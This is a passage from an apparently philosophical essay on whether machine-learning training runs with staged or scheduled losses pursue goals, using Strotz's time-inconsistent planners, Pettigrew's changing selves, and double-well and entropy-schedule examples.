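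People also act in stages. Builders lay foundations for the sake of the house, and if they learn the house will have an extra storey, they dig deeper. But a person's preferences can change from one year to the next without any goal connecting the changes. A scheduled run might resemble either the builders or the person with changing preferences.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) studies people who make a plan and then abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Suppose someone has 100 units of food for three days. Enjoyment grows with the logarithm of the amount eaten each day, and the person gives today a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of ½. On the first day, the best plan is to eat 50, 25 and 25 units. On the second day, that day's weight rises to 1 while the third day's stays at ½, so the best split of the remaining 50 units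 is now about 33 and 17.

Strotz proves that a person is sure to keep to such plans only if the weights fall at a constant rate. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the plan is 57, 29 and 14 units, and on the second day the best way to divide the remaining 43 is still 29 and 14. If the rate varies, the person may follow only the start of each plan before replacing it with a new one. A person who foresees this can bind their future self, for instance with a savings contract, or choose only plans that they will follow. Strotz concludes that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", with no obvious way to decide whose preferences should count.

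A clock schedule resembles a binding commitment, since the engineer fixes in advance what will happen later. The comparison between the updates and Strotz's planner is weaker, because the planner considers all three days on every day and only the weights he gives them change, while an ordinary gradient step in the first stage does not use the later losses.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers whether a person whose values seem to change might have one fixed set of values throughout. Someone who enjoys lemon sorbet on Mondays and chocolate ice cream on Fridays may value pleasure in eating all week, while the food that provides it changes. A count-based novelty bonus fits this description well, because its formula stays the same as the states that count as novel change.

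Pettigrew argues that this solution fails in other cases. A writer might spend years wanting to have finished a novel, but lose interest once it is done. The writer never has what they want while they want it, so adding up satisfaction moment by moment gives no reason to write the book. Yet Pettigrew thinks writing it could still be rational.

Another problem is that the solution makes changing one's values too attractive. A person choosing between two careers would have to accept a complete change of values if the new values were slightly easier to satisfy. The equivalent objective for a training run would be to satisfy whichever loss is current, and the easiest way to achieve that would be to replace the loss with one that every policy satisfies perfectly. Gradient steps aren't directed at replacing the loss, so one cannot turn a sequence of losses into a single goal simply by adding up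 how well the run does on each.

Pettigrew instead recommends basing decisions on a weighted combination of past, present and future values. In a later summary, *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes a person in this position as "an aggregate of different selves". A gradient step uses only the current loss, so it does not combine losses in this way. But if the losses alternate faster than the parameters can respond, as when a program shuffles two kinds of example together, the run settles close to the minimum of their average.

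### Does the first stage prepare for the second?

If a run were following a plan of its own, we would expect its early updates to depend on what comes later. We can check this in the double-well example with a run that starts at x = 0.5, with k = −1 in the first stage and k = 0.1 in the second. The first loss has only one valley, at −1.325, so gradient descent goes there. The run then stays on the left in the second stage, where the loss has two valleys and the left one is worse.

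A process that prepared for the second stage would accept a higher loss in the first. If it stayed to the right of −0.101, the barrier's position at k = 0.1, the second stage would take it to the better valley. Ordinary gradient descent does not do this. Changing the second loss during the first stage leaves every remaining first-stage update exactly the same, so any plan seems to belong to the engineer.

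One reply is that a tool can carry out a plan that it does not represent. A washing machine soaks, washes and spins in an order that gets clothes clean. It would soak them the same way even if someone had disabled the spin, but the cycle still has a purpose, which comes from its designers. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

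How well this reply works depends on how the engineers chose the schedule. Their choice passes the causal test if they compared several schedules and would have picked another had the results been different. It fails if they copied the numbers from an earlier project and would have done so regardless of the effects. The people who first chose those numbers may have had a purpose, but it may not suit the new run.

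Meta-gradients are a partial exception because they adjust a coefficient according to its effect on a later score. Suppose the program can adjust k during the first stage, and the outer score is the loss at k = 0.1 after the next step. From x = 0.5, raising k moves the run to the right, towards the better valley, and improves the score, so the program raises k. Changing the outer score would also change the adjustments during the first stage.

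But from x = −0.5, a small move to the left improves the score, so the same method lowers k and steers towards the worse valley. To reach the better valley, it would have to accept a worse score until it crossed the barrier. Looking one step ahead is therefore not enough to plan the whole run, although a program that looked further ahead might find the better route.

### The case for the last loss

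The last loss often determines where a run ends up. In the three-stage example, the policy would still end at 98% if the first two entropy weights were 3 and 0.1, but it would end at 73% if the last weight were 1 instead of 0.25. Someone could therefore predict the result without seeing the earlier part of the schedule. This satisfies Dennett's test, at least for the outcome, and Flint's test for disturbances to the parameters.

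Lasting traces of earlier stages do not necessarily refute this view. Flint points out that a tree that loses some branches ends up with a different shape but still grows to its full size. A target can contain many states. If an early entropy bonus determines which of two equally good policies the run reaches, the run's target may still have been the whole set of best policies.

A run that ends in the worse of two valleys is harder to explain as pursuing its last loss. One could include the bottom of every valley in the target, as Flint does for a ball rolling in a landscape with several low points. But then pursuing the last loss means only that the run will stop somewhere the slope is zero. This view also does little to explain the earlier stages, whose updates would be the same whatever the last loss was.

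### The case for a sequence

We can predict more of what happens during the run if we describe it as pursuing a series of objectives, one after another. We would then expect the policy to return to 88% after a disturbance in the second stage, to adapt to swapped rewards, and not to prepare for the third stage. This description is compatible with path dependence because each stage starts from wherever the previous one ended.

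These predictions require each stage to last long enough for the parameters to get close to its target, which can't happen if the loss changes much faster than the parameters can adjust. In Pleines and colleagues' experiment, the entropy weight fell gradually over 50,000 updates, so a strict list would contain almost as many objectives as updates and add little to the schedule itself.

It is also unclear what makes the sequence belong to a single pursuer. Strotz imagines a family in which the oldest brother divides the income from an estate each year, then dies and leaves the decision to the next. Each brother has preferences about how to divide the money, but it does not follow that the estate has preferences or that the family has a goal that passes from one brother to the next.

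### The case for no objective

A description without goals can explain everything a training run does. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, observes that instead of saying a thermostat tries to keep a room near 68 degrees, we can say only that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. A training run's update rule is the same kind of description, and it determines every step given the starting parameters, the data and the random numbers.

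Dennett answers arguments like this by imagining Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. They would miss a real pattern if they did not notice that many different movements would place the same order. Training has such patterns too. In the three-stage example, the policy would still settle at 73%, 88% and 98% with a different network, random seed or standard optimiser. The current objective explains why these runs settle at the same values, although their individual updates differ.

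This reply works better for what happens within a stage than for the change between stages. When a fixed schedule lowers the entropy weight from 1 to 0.5, the list of step numbers fully predicts the change, and crediting the run with a reason for it doesn't improve the prediction. When a feedback controller sets the weight, crediting the run with a goal can help, because the entropy target predicts how the weight will respond if the rewards change.
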